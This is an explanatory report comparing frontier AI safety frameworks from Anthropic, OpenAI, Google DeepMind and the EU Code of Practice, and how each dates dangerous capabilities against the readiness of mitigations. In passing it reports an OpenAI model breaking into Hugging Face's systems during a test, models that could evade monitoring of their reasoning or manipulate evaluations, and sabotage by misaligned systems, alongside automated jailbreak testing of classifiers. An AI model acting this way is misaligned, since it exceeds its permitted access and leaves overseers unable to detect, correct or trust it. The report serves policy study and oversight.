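# Which way should AI safety frameworks err when dating dangerous capabilities and alignment readiness?

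## What are the two dates, and why does a safety framework depend on them?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its models for the ability to cause severe harm, and what it will do once a model has that ability. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve such policies and finds that the dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Most of these policies contain capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability, and all of them list mitigations, which are measures that lower the risk from a capable model.

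An if-then commitment links a capability threshold to its mitigations. The developer promises that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y will be in place, and that it will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to prepare them. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, explained it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

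Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold when its advice would give someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. From then on, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so well that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor even store it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once there are signs that the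 threshold is near.

### From one company's policy to law

The idea took shape in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which proposed that developers keep their protective measures ahead of their models' dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company said that perhaps the framework's most notable feature was a commitment to pause whenever Anthropic's ability to build models outran its ability to make them safe. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

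In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and Zhipu, had agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits the signatories to name thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It also commits them not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, of which nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

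Legislators then made the documents compulsory. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define thresholds and apply mitigations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds its framework requirement identical to California's. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

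Under California's law, companies choose their own thresholds and any assumptions about timing behind them. Those assumptions are often hard to identify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve developers, found commitments vague enough that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described fuller frameworks that still had "weak teeth". Some lacked quantitative thresholds or clear decision-making authority.

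### The arrival date and the readiness date

The outcome of an if-then commitment depends on two dates. The arrival date is when a model first has a given dangerous capability, whether or not anyone has measured it. The readiness date is when adequate mitigations for that capability work. In Karnofsky's example, arrival is the first day some model could coach the novice through building a weapon. Readiness requires both restrictions on use and security for the model's weights, so its date is the later of the two.

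If alignment is ready before the dangerous capability arrives, the developer can keep its promise by doing little more than paying for the mitigations. If the capability arrives first, the developer must hold the model back until alignment is ready or break its promise. If nobody has measured the capability yet, the developer may also take the risk without knowing it.

Developers already make both judgements, though not under these names. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes frameworks as using two thresholds in sequence. A model crosses an "enabling capability threshold" when its abilities could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards. The developer then asks whether the safeguards are good enough for it to deploy the model or train it further. A developer that answers yes is asserting that the readiness date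 has passed.

### Why some mitigations can have a schedule

How well readiness can be forecast depends on the mitigation. Misuse safeguards keep users from getting harmful help, and security prevents theft of the model's weights. Alignment work is meant to keep the model from causing severe harm through its own actions, for instance by deceiving its developers to pursue goals they never gave it.

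Filters against misuse are the most like ordinary engineering, but in 2024 Karnofsky still called reliable refusal of harmful requests an open problem, with no guarantee of a solution within any particular time. In a review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it went on to build classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and activated them with its other stricter safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky (2026), who had by then joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy, gives an insider's account of the work in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Staff had to fit the classifiers into production systems, keep running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, rule on requests for exemptions, and get partner platforms to run the same checks.

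A manager can give each of those tasks an owner and a deadline. The company can test whether the work is done by hiring people to attack the filter and counting how often they get through, and this test works on current models. Managers could not schedule the work until researchers had a method that worked, but after that the remaining uncertainty was of a familiar kind.

The date when security will be ready is harder to predict. Engineers know many of the measures, but the highest standard in a report by the research institute RAND, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" to meet. Meeting it will probably require help from national security agencies, whose work a company can't plan as it plans its own.

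Alignment readiness is the point at which a developer can show with good evidence that a model of a given capability will not cause severe harm through its own conduct. METR warned in 2023 that protection against the most extreme capabilities might depend on advances in basic science that would take a long and unpredictable time. Karnofsky's 2026 essay gives reasons to think so. Some of the risks may not appear until systems are highly advanced, so they are hard to study beforehand. Much of the research is also exploratory. It may produce a strong understanding of the problem, perhaps because AI systems speed up the research, or leave developers with only an educated guess about the level of risk.

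An engineer can estimate when a filter will be ready by dividing the job into known steps and estimating how long each will take. Nobody can yet list the steps to alignment readiness, and there is no test that would show the work was finished. Anthropic conceded in its first framework that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was generally not possible at the time. A date for alignment readiness is therefore a forecast about scientific discovery, and a plan that treats it as a delivery date assumes that the hardest part, making the discoveries, will be done on time.

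### A promise that needs no dates, and a plan that does

If-then commitments were attractive because they seemed to make forecasting unnecessary. In 2023 and 2024, people disagreed sharply about whether dangerous capabilities were imminent or decades off. Karnofsky argued that both camps could accept the same conditional promise, since people who expected the capability soon would expect the promise to bring important mitigations soon, while those who expected it late or never would expect the promise to require little beyond running tests. METR had made much the same case a year earlier, with the proviso that the tests must be accurate enough. The Frontier Model Forum later added that a concrete trigger should keep developers from investing in safeguards too soon or introducing them too late.

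The argument is sound as an account of what people can agree to, but a developer that waits for the trigger before building mitigations will not have them in time to keep the promise. Karnofsky recognises this in his paper and suggests that a company draw up a roadmap along the lines of "we expect the threshold capability in N years", and staff its teams so that the mitigations exist by then. N is an estimate of when the capability will arrive. To know when the teams must start, the company must also estimate how long their work will take.

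In a hypothetical example, a company expects a model to cross the biological threshold in 24 months, and believes that a filter takes 9 months to build and adequate security takes 18. It can start on security in month 6 and on the filter in month 15 and still finish both on time. If the capability instead arrives in month 12, security is still a year from completion and work on the filter has not begun. The company has not broken its promise, but its N was wrong. If the threshold also requires alignment readiness, the company cannot calculate a start date because there is no build time to subtract, so the only defensible choice is to start immediately.

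Anthropic faced this problem with its own higher thresholds. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of models crossing them within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protection in place by then without a pause that might last years, or a focus on security intense enough to have a similar effect. Version 3.0 of the policy therefore moved away from the implied promise to pause unilaterally.

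Readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong objected that a company is not committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment at will. Karnofsky replied that his earlier writing had always relied on eventual regulation and had allowed for escape clauses. Whoever is right about what Anthropic had promised, comparing the two dates was a major reason the promise came to look unworkable.

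### Four pairings of beliefs

Pessimism can mean expecting dangerous capabilities early, expecting mitigations late, or both. Either expectation implies a longer period in which a dangerous model might exist without adequate protection.

| Dangerous capability | Working mitigation | What a developer who believed this would do |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | Build the mitigations at once and go on training models, checking that the work stays ahead |
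| Early | Late | Slow or stop capability work, restrict use of existing models, fund research and seek help from governments |
| Late | Early | Keep testing, and leave most of the building until the tests show the threshold getting closer |
| Late | Late | Start the long research now, with no need yet to slow training |

The labels "early" and "late" are too coarse to show which date comes first. A developer that expects the capability in two years and the mitigation in one has a year to spare. If those dates were reversed, both would still be early, but the developer would go a year without the mitigation. The order matters in the same way when both dates are late.

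A company can also hold different beliefs about the two dates for different dangers. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons fit the first row reasonably well, since the company treated the capability as possibly near and the safeguard as something it could build. Karnofsky's view of protection against state attackers fits the second row, where the capability is expected early and the safeguard late. The case for holding back capability is strongest there. The beliefs in the other rows mainly affect when a developer starts work and how much of that work is research.

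### False alarms and late alarms

A developer that acts on such estimates can be wrong about arrival in two ways. It can raise a false alarm, acting as if a model has crossed a threshold when it hasn't, or a late alarm, failing to act when a model has crossed it. Unless the tests improve, lowering the trigger makes late alarms rarer but false alarms more common. METR wanted tests that would catch early warning signs without constant false alarms, but admitted in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building them.

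Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell which error, if any, a developer made. Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after an effort that included a randomised controlled trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", and a precaution taken in it may turn out to have been either unnecessary or well timed.

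Expectations about readiness can also distort the judgement about arrival. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the capabilities at the next thresholds, because under the old policy crossing one would have required a pause or slowdown. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls. But any developer bound by such a promise would have the same incentive. The further off its mitigations are, the more it has to lose by admitting that the capability has arrived, and the greater the risk that it will admit this late.

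## How do frameworks decide that a dangerous capability has arrived?

A framework's requirements affect how easily a reluctant developer can deny that a dangerous capability has arrived. No test can directly show that a model would help a novice build a biological weapon, so developers measure related abilities, such as solving laboratory problems, and judge what the scores imply about the danger. A framework tends to date a capability early if it sets its warning level below the level that worries the developer, or if it counts doubtful results as crossing the threshold. It tends to date a capability late if it lets the developer wait for proof, or if it sets the threshold so high that a model could do serious harm before reaching it.

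### A buffer measured in computing power

Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, set a numerical safety margin. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic's own models were at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. The margin was needed because training moves in large steps and thorough tests take time, so a model could pass from one level to the next before anyone checked.

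Anthropic therefore aimed to have its tests trigger below the level of ability it considered dangerous, with a sixfold gap in "effective compute" between the two. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model of a given ability would have needed if training methods had never improved, so it counts better methods as well as more hardware. The company also promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

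The fourfold testing interval and the sixfold safety margin work together. Suppose that the tests trigger at 1 unit of effective compute and the danger begins at 6. A model that passes at slightly under 1 can grow to slightly under 4 before the next test. That test triggers while the model is still a factor of 1.5 below the danger point, so training can in principle continue while staff finish the evaluation. If tests came only at every eightfold increase, the same model could go from passing to dangerous with no test in between.

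Because such a buffer is fixed in compute, it gives a developer less time when progress is faster. In a later version of its policy, Anthropic used ninefold annual growth in effective compute to illustrate normal progress. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts nearly ten months, and the factor of 1.5 left in the worst case lasts a little over two months. If progress were twice as fast, both periods would halve.

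Anthropic also allowed for abilities that its testers had failed to bring out. It counted a model as level 3 if the model could do the dangerous task immediately, or after further work costing less than 1 percent of the total training cost. That work might be fine-tuning, better prompts, or software that lets the model use tools. Anthropic did not lower a model's level for safety training, because a thief could almost certainly remove that training within the same 1 percent budget.

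The company planned for false alarms too. If a test triggered before the required protections were ready, it would pause training and investigate. If staff found that the test had triggered more than six times too early, and that the model was nowhere near the next level, they could write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. If the model had already overshot, they would lock down its weights, and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic thus treated the sixfold figure as a target and meant to correct errors in either direction.

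### Why the number disappeared

Anthropic dropped both the sixfold buffer and the 1 percent rule in version 2.0 of the policy, on 15 October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons in its changelog: specific methods may go out of date as research moves on, and the science of evaluation was not mature enough for "confident predictions about the precise buffer" to require. Staff instead had to match the efforts they would expect from potential adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. The company also doubled the calendar interval between full assessments to six months, because it found that the three-month rule had pushed teams to test frequently when they should have been improving the tests.

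In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish a sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not produce confident predictions of that kind, so staff had relied on observation and rough estimates. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. The company judged the risk minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

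Anthropic had a good case against the sixfold margin. A developer can't know that a test triggers six times below the dangerous level without knowing where that level is, which is what the tests are supposed to find out. But not knowing how large the gap is is a reason to leave more room, and nothing in the company's explanation supports leaving less.

Google DeepMind has kept an alert threshold below the critical level but has not specified how far below. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds mitigations. The third version, from September 2025, describes "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold meant to flag when a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The gap between the two levels therefore has to cover the progress the company expects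 between rounds. If progress makes this safety buffer inadequate, DeepMind may test more often or move the alert threshold.

This handles acceleration better than a fixed multiple of compute, because a faster pace calls for an earlier alert. But it depends on DeepMind noticing the faster pace in time and revising when the alert triggers. After an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response, which internal councils review. The alert does not automatically bring the mitigations into force.

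### Who has to prove what

Anthropic replaced its numerical buffer with a burden of proof. Under version 2.2, set out in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each capability threshold. The case had four parts:

- a map of the likeliest and most serious ways in which someone could use the model to cause catastrophe
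- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- a demonstration that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw useful help out of it, working with a version that had no safety training to hide its abilities
- an informal forecast of how far the results would improve before the next round of full testing.

If the company could not make this case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. It would apply the stricter safeguards and then check that the model had not also reached the next threshold.

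This rule leans markedly towards an early date. An inconclusive result was now enough to trigger safeguards, whereas in 2023 a model had to set off a test first. Anthropic expected that there might be "a substantial period" in which its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it could not rule out the risk. It accepted that it might run the safeguards throughout that period. It applied this rule when it activated its stricter protections in May 2025.

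For automated AI research, the company added a different kind of margin. It first tested whether a model could do something easier, a wide range of software tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. If the model could not, staff treated the more dangerous ability as ruled out. An earlier milestone gives warning even when nobody knows how much compute separates it from the threshold, but the warning is reliable only if models gain the easier ability first.

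The policy did not quantify "sufficiently far," however, so two careful people could read the same results differently. The company said it left a margin for improvements that a moderately resourced group might make to a stolen model in the months after testing, but conceded that such improvements were very hard to estimate. When a model tested just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, was allowed but not required to limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. The officer and the chief executive made the final determination. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, before going ahead, but did not need their consent.

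OpenAI leans the same way in practice but has promised less. Its Preparedness Framework has two levels. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and must have safeguards before release. A Critical model could open new routes to severe harm, and must have safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, describes how the company judges doubtful cases. OpenAI treats the abilities a model shows in a single round of testing as a lower bound on what it can do. On some tests, a low score helps rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold "out of an abundance of caution" when it had no direct evidence that they were but could not rule it out.

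In 2025 Anthropic said it would act as though a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI reports that it has done so, and offers this as an example of the "appropriate safety margins" it applies. It does not say how large those margins are, and it decides whether a model has crossed the threshold by a holistic judgement of all the evidence. OpenAI could therefore stop erring on the side of caution without breaking any rule it has published.

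The burden of proof matters most where a capability interferes with its own measurement. OpenAI has three tiers for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It describes most of these tiers as exploratory. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. Such a model might therefore appear in testing not to have reached the tier. A developer that waited for positive evidence could wait indefinitely, while one that had to rule the ability out would at least notice that it could not.

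### What counts as arrival

An early alarm is of little use if the threshold is too high. For weapons, developers ask how much a model adds to what people could do without it, so the result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline included AI systems already on the market, each new model would add only a little, and many small improvements could add up to a dangerous capability without any single model reaching the threshold.

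Both companies have guarded against this by fixing the comparison. In 2023, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from its baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". OpenAI compares the help a model would give a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat with the help available from the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic now asks whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, and its baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A framework with a fixed baseline tends to date capabilities early, because the bar doesn't rise as models improve.

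Anthropic's definition for automated AI research has moved the other way. From March 2025, its policy had two thresholds. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that confidently ruling out even the lower threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. The rewritten policy, published two weeks later, has no equivalent of the entry-level test.

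The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic will consider the threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI capabilities progress at double the normal rate and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling.

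To meet the doubling condition, progress must run at twice the rate the company would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without significant help from AI over at least three generations of models. If a normal year brought ninefold growth in effective compute, a doubled year would bring roughly eighty-one-fold growth. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

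Under the July revision, a company also does not cross the threshold if AI tools speed up research dramatically while other sources of progress dry up, leaving the overall pace level. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should catch the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and that a level trend might simply continue. That aim is coherent, but it means a company could rely on AI for most of its research progress and still be below the threshold. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure.

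However, Anthropic's policy treats the doubling as having occurred if the company either observes the faster rate or expects it, so the company need not wait for a finished model to show the effect. Anthropic used this provision in November 2026. It told investors that it had met the threshold based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR, though, thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

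OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two indicators for the Critical level of self-improvement, and a model can reach that level by meeting either one. The leading indicator is being a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months. A test that used only the lagging indicator would therefore detect the capability after the company had already had it for months.

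Acting on expectation avoids that delay, but Anthropic has not specified how likely the doubling must be or how far ahead to look. The policy would allow one executive to declare the threshold met on a 30 percent chance of doubling within two years, and another to wait until they were nearly certain that the next model would bring it.

Anthropic has also dropped the rule that a threshold counts as crossed when there is doubt. It now commits to discussing whether it believes it has crossed each threshold in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It says it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide this. The change makes little difference at the lowest biological threshold, where the company is keeping its existing protections anyway. It matters more at higher thresholds, where the framework no longer prescribes how to treat an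 unclear result.

The threshold for misaligned AI systems is an exception. A system meets it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could *plausibly* carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Nobody has to prove that the system could do this, or show that it would. Anthropic then recommends a safety argument, which may be quite simple at first and rest mainly on what the system cannot do.

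### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two developments that underscored the growing risks. An OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Separately, preliminary evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

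The break-in exposed a weakness that a better release threshold would not have fixed. The model was unreleased, and OpenAI was not monitoring it. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If a company assesses what a model can do only as release approaches, its framework can detect a dangerous capability late, even if it treats every doubtful result as crossing the threshold.

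OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. It now requires monitoring that samples every token, the small units of text a model produces, during reinforcement learning on its most capable models. According to Constantin, this uses about 20 percent more computing power. On 1 September the company confirmed Astra as its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model received this designation because, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction.

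Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices" at the time. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) sets out separate controls for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI has therefore changed its practices before its rules, and readers must piece together from several announcements what would make it declare a capability present.

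Who makes that judgement is also less clear than it was. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

### The European text

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in its final text of July 2025, is the most explicit about the purpose of a safety margin. Signatories must apply one when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it must account for three sources of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, which is more likely if testers under-elicited the model's capabilities or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past. Someone may also circumvent or disable the mitigations.

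The Code thus includes doubt about the capability and doubt about the safeguards in the same margin. The company frameworks mostly assess the two separately, each with its own standard of proof. But the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or how to combine its parts, so a developer could add a separate allowance for each kind of doubt or choose one modest figure to cover them all.

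The Code also requires an estimated arrival date, which the companies' own policies have generally left out. For the risk tiers they define, signatories must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. A company therefore has to defend the "N years" that was a private planning figure in Karnofsky's roadmap, though only to the Commission's AI Office. The public may see only a summary of the framework, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

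### How the written rules compare

Safety frameworks leave much unspecified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, graded twelve developers on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The best framework scored 34 percent, the worst 8 percent and the median 18 percent. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Developers generally did not quantify how much risk they would tolerate.

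These marks assess what a company has written down. They don't measure whether it declares a dangerous capability at the right time, and a developer with a vague document could still act early. Anthropic has since replaced the text that the study graded, and OpenAI has said it will replace its own. The low marks do matter in one way to the question of which way frameworks err, because outsiders can't judge whether a safety margin is generous or thin unless the company states how much risk it will tolerate.

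When it is unclear whether a dangerous capability has arrived, the main frameworks lean toward treating it as present, although Anthropic's has weakened on this point since 2025. None of the frameworks now in force specifies how large its safety margin is.

| Framework | What triggers a finding of arrival | Margin | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Failure to show that the model is "sufficiently far" from the threshold | Headroom for later improvements, with no number | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
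| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | The company's judgement in a Risk Report; for automated research, progress that it observes or expects | No stated buffer; "expect" and "plausible" allow early action | The same two; the board and the Trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on risks that other developers' models pose anyway |
| OpenAI (rewrite announced August 2026) | Holistic judgement; in practice, sometimes failure to rule the threshold out | "Appropriate safety margins", with no number | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation |
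| Google DeepMind, third version (2025) | An alert threshold, followed by an assessment of how close the model is to the critical level | Enough to cover progress until the next tests, with no number | The company, with review by internal councils |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Measurable risk tiers that each signatory defines | Must cover capability gains, faulty assessments and failing mitigations, with no number | The signatory, which reports to the AI Office |

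## What do frameworks assume about when mitigations will be ready?

A developer that promises to stop until adequate protections exist isn't forecasting when they will be ready, because the pause lasts as long as the protections take, even if that is forever. A developer that promises to carry on with the protections it has planned is either forecasting that they will work by the time the dangerous capability arrives or accepting the danger if they don't. That forecast is optimistic when researchers have yet to invent some of the protections.

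Suppose a company expects both a dangerous capability and the protection against it in twelve months, but the protection takes thirty. If the company has promised to stop until the protection is ready, it loses eighteen months of progress. If it has promised only to follow its plan, the public is exposed to a dangerous model for eighteen months. The company loses much less in the second case, so it has less reason to correct its forecast.

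### Anthropic's move from a pledge to a plan

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was on its face to stop if its safeguards were not ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a public promise not to train or deploy models able to cause a catastrophe unless safety and security measures keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic did not estimate when such measures would exist for future models, and the pledge did not require it to.

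Anthropic's pledge to stop always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces it through the footnotes. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The pledge therefore depended on competitors' behaviour well before Anthropic dropped it.

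Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists, for each capability threshold, what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and, in a separate column, what the whole industry should do. Anthropic explained the split as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

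The two columns differ most at the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer who reaches it make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The argument should also show that malicious insiders with full access would gain no significant help, and the precautions have to cover the chief executive. Finally, it should show that the models themselves have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own.

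Anthropic plans to run ambitious security research projects, record and analyse everything important that happens in its AI development, assess its models' alignment, improve its own attacks on its safeguards, and publish externally reviewed reports on all this. It could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends to the industry, because security at RAND's level 4, roughly what Anthropic thinks the argument would require, appears only among the recommendations. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin from strong future protections that it could relax if competitors did not match them, and now begins from weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

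For misaligned models, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to describing its systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the level of risk. Anthropic expects that it will continually be able to show that its systems will not carry out sabotage leading to catastrophe, which is a forecast that alignment work will keep pace with every new model. It offers no guarantee, for the good reason that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

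### Commitments that depend on competitors

Appendix A of the policy sets out the circumstances in which Anthropic still promises to delay. These involve "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research.

- **Anthropic is well ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
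- **Every competitor at that level is careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that they can all make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- **One competitor finds a better mitigation.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but it need not delay.

None of these requires a delay when capable competitors are close behind and careless, which is the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. They also don't require one when Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to decide which case applies.

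Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause anyway, and its current policy adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. In June, according to Fortune (2026), it supported a pause on AI development if several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), has since called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he wants the industry to slow down. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The old pledge required the company to have protections before it continued, whereas under Amodei's test it would continue even if protections were late, unless it became convinced that they were impossible.

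Anthropic has sometimes acted more strictly than the text of its framework requires. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company reports that it paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error) for several weeks. Staff used the time to build a classifier to monitor them, and some environments stayed paused after most training had resumed. The company could wait for this mitigation because it was software that took weeks to build. The episode is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do about a mitigation that might take years.

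### How the roadmap goals have fared

Version 3 replaced the old pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious, yet achievable" and says they are "not hard commitments" but targets against which it will openly grade itself. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this left almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, since Anthropic promises good arguments and also decides which arguments are good.

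The grading at least produces a record of forecasts about readiness, which almost no other developer has provided. The table shows the status of Anthropic's goals on 19 October 2026, based on its current roadmap and its archive of former goals.

| Goal | First target date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March; no further dated goal set |
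| Begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Moonshot: study how the company would work under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Moonshot: prototype to check which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Check that training and behaviour match Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired with no replacement |
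| Automated attacks on safeguards that outperform outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October |
| Investigate misuse automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Monitor all critical AI development ("eyes on everything") | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

The automated attacks were the clearest success. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and it wanted an internal system that did better than all of them together. According to its *Previous goals* archive, the company had only "moderate confidence" in meeting this goal because it was a research problem. Anthropic tested the system on eight questions against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other.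 It took one or two days, while the outside testers had taken weeks or months.

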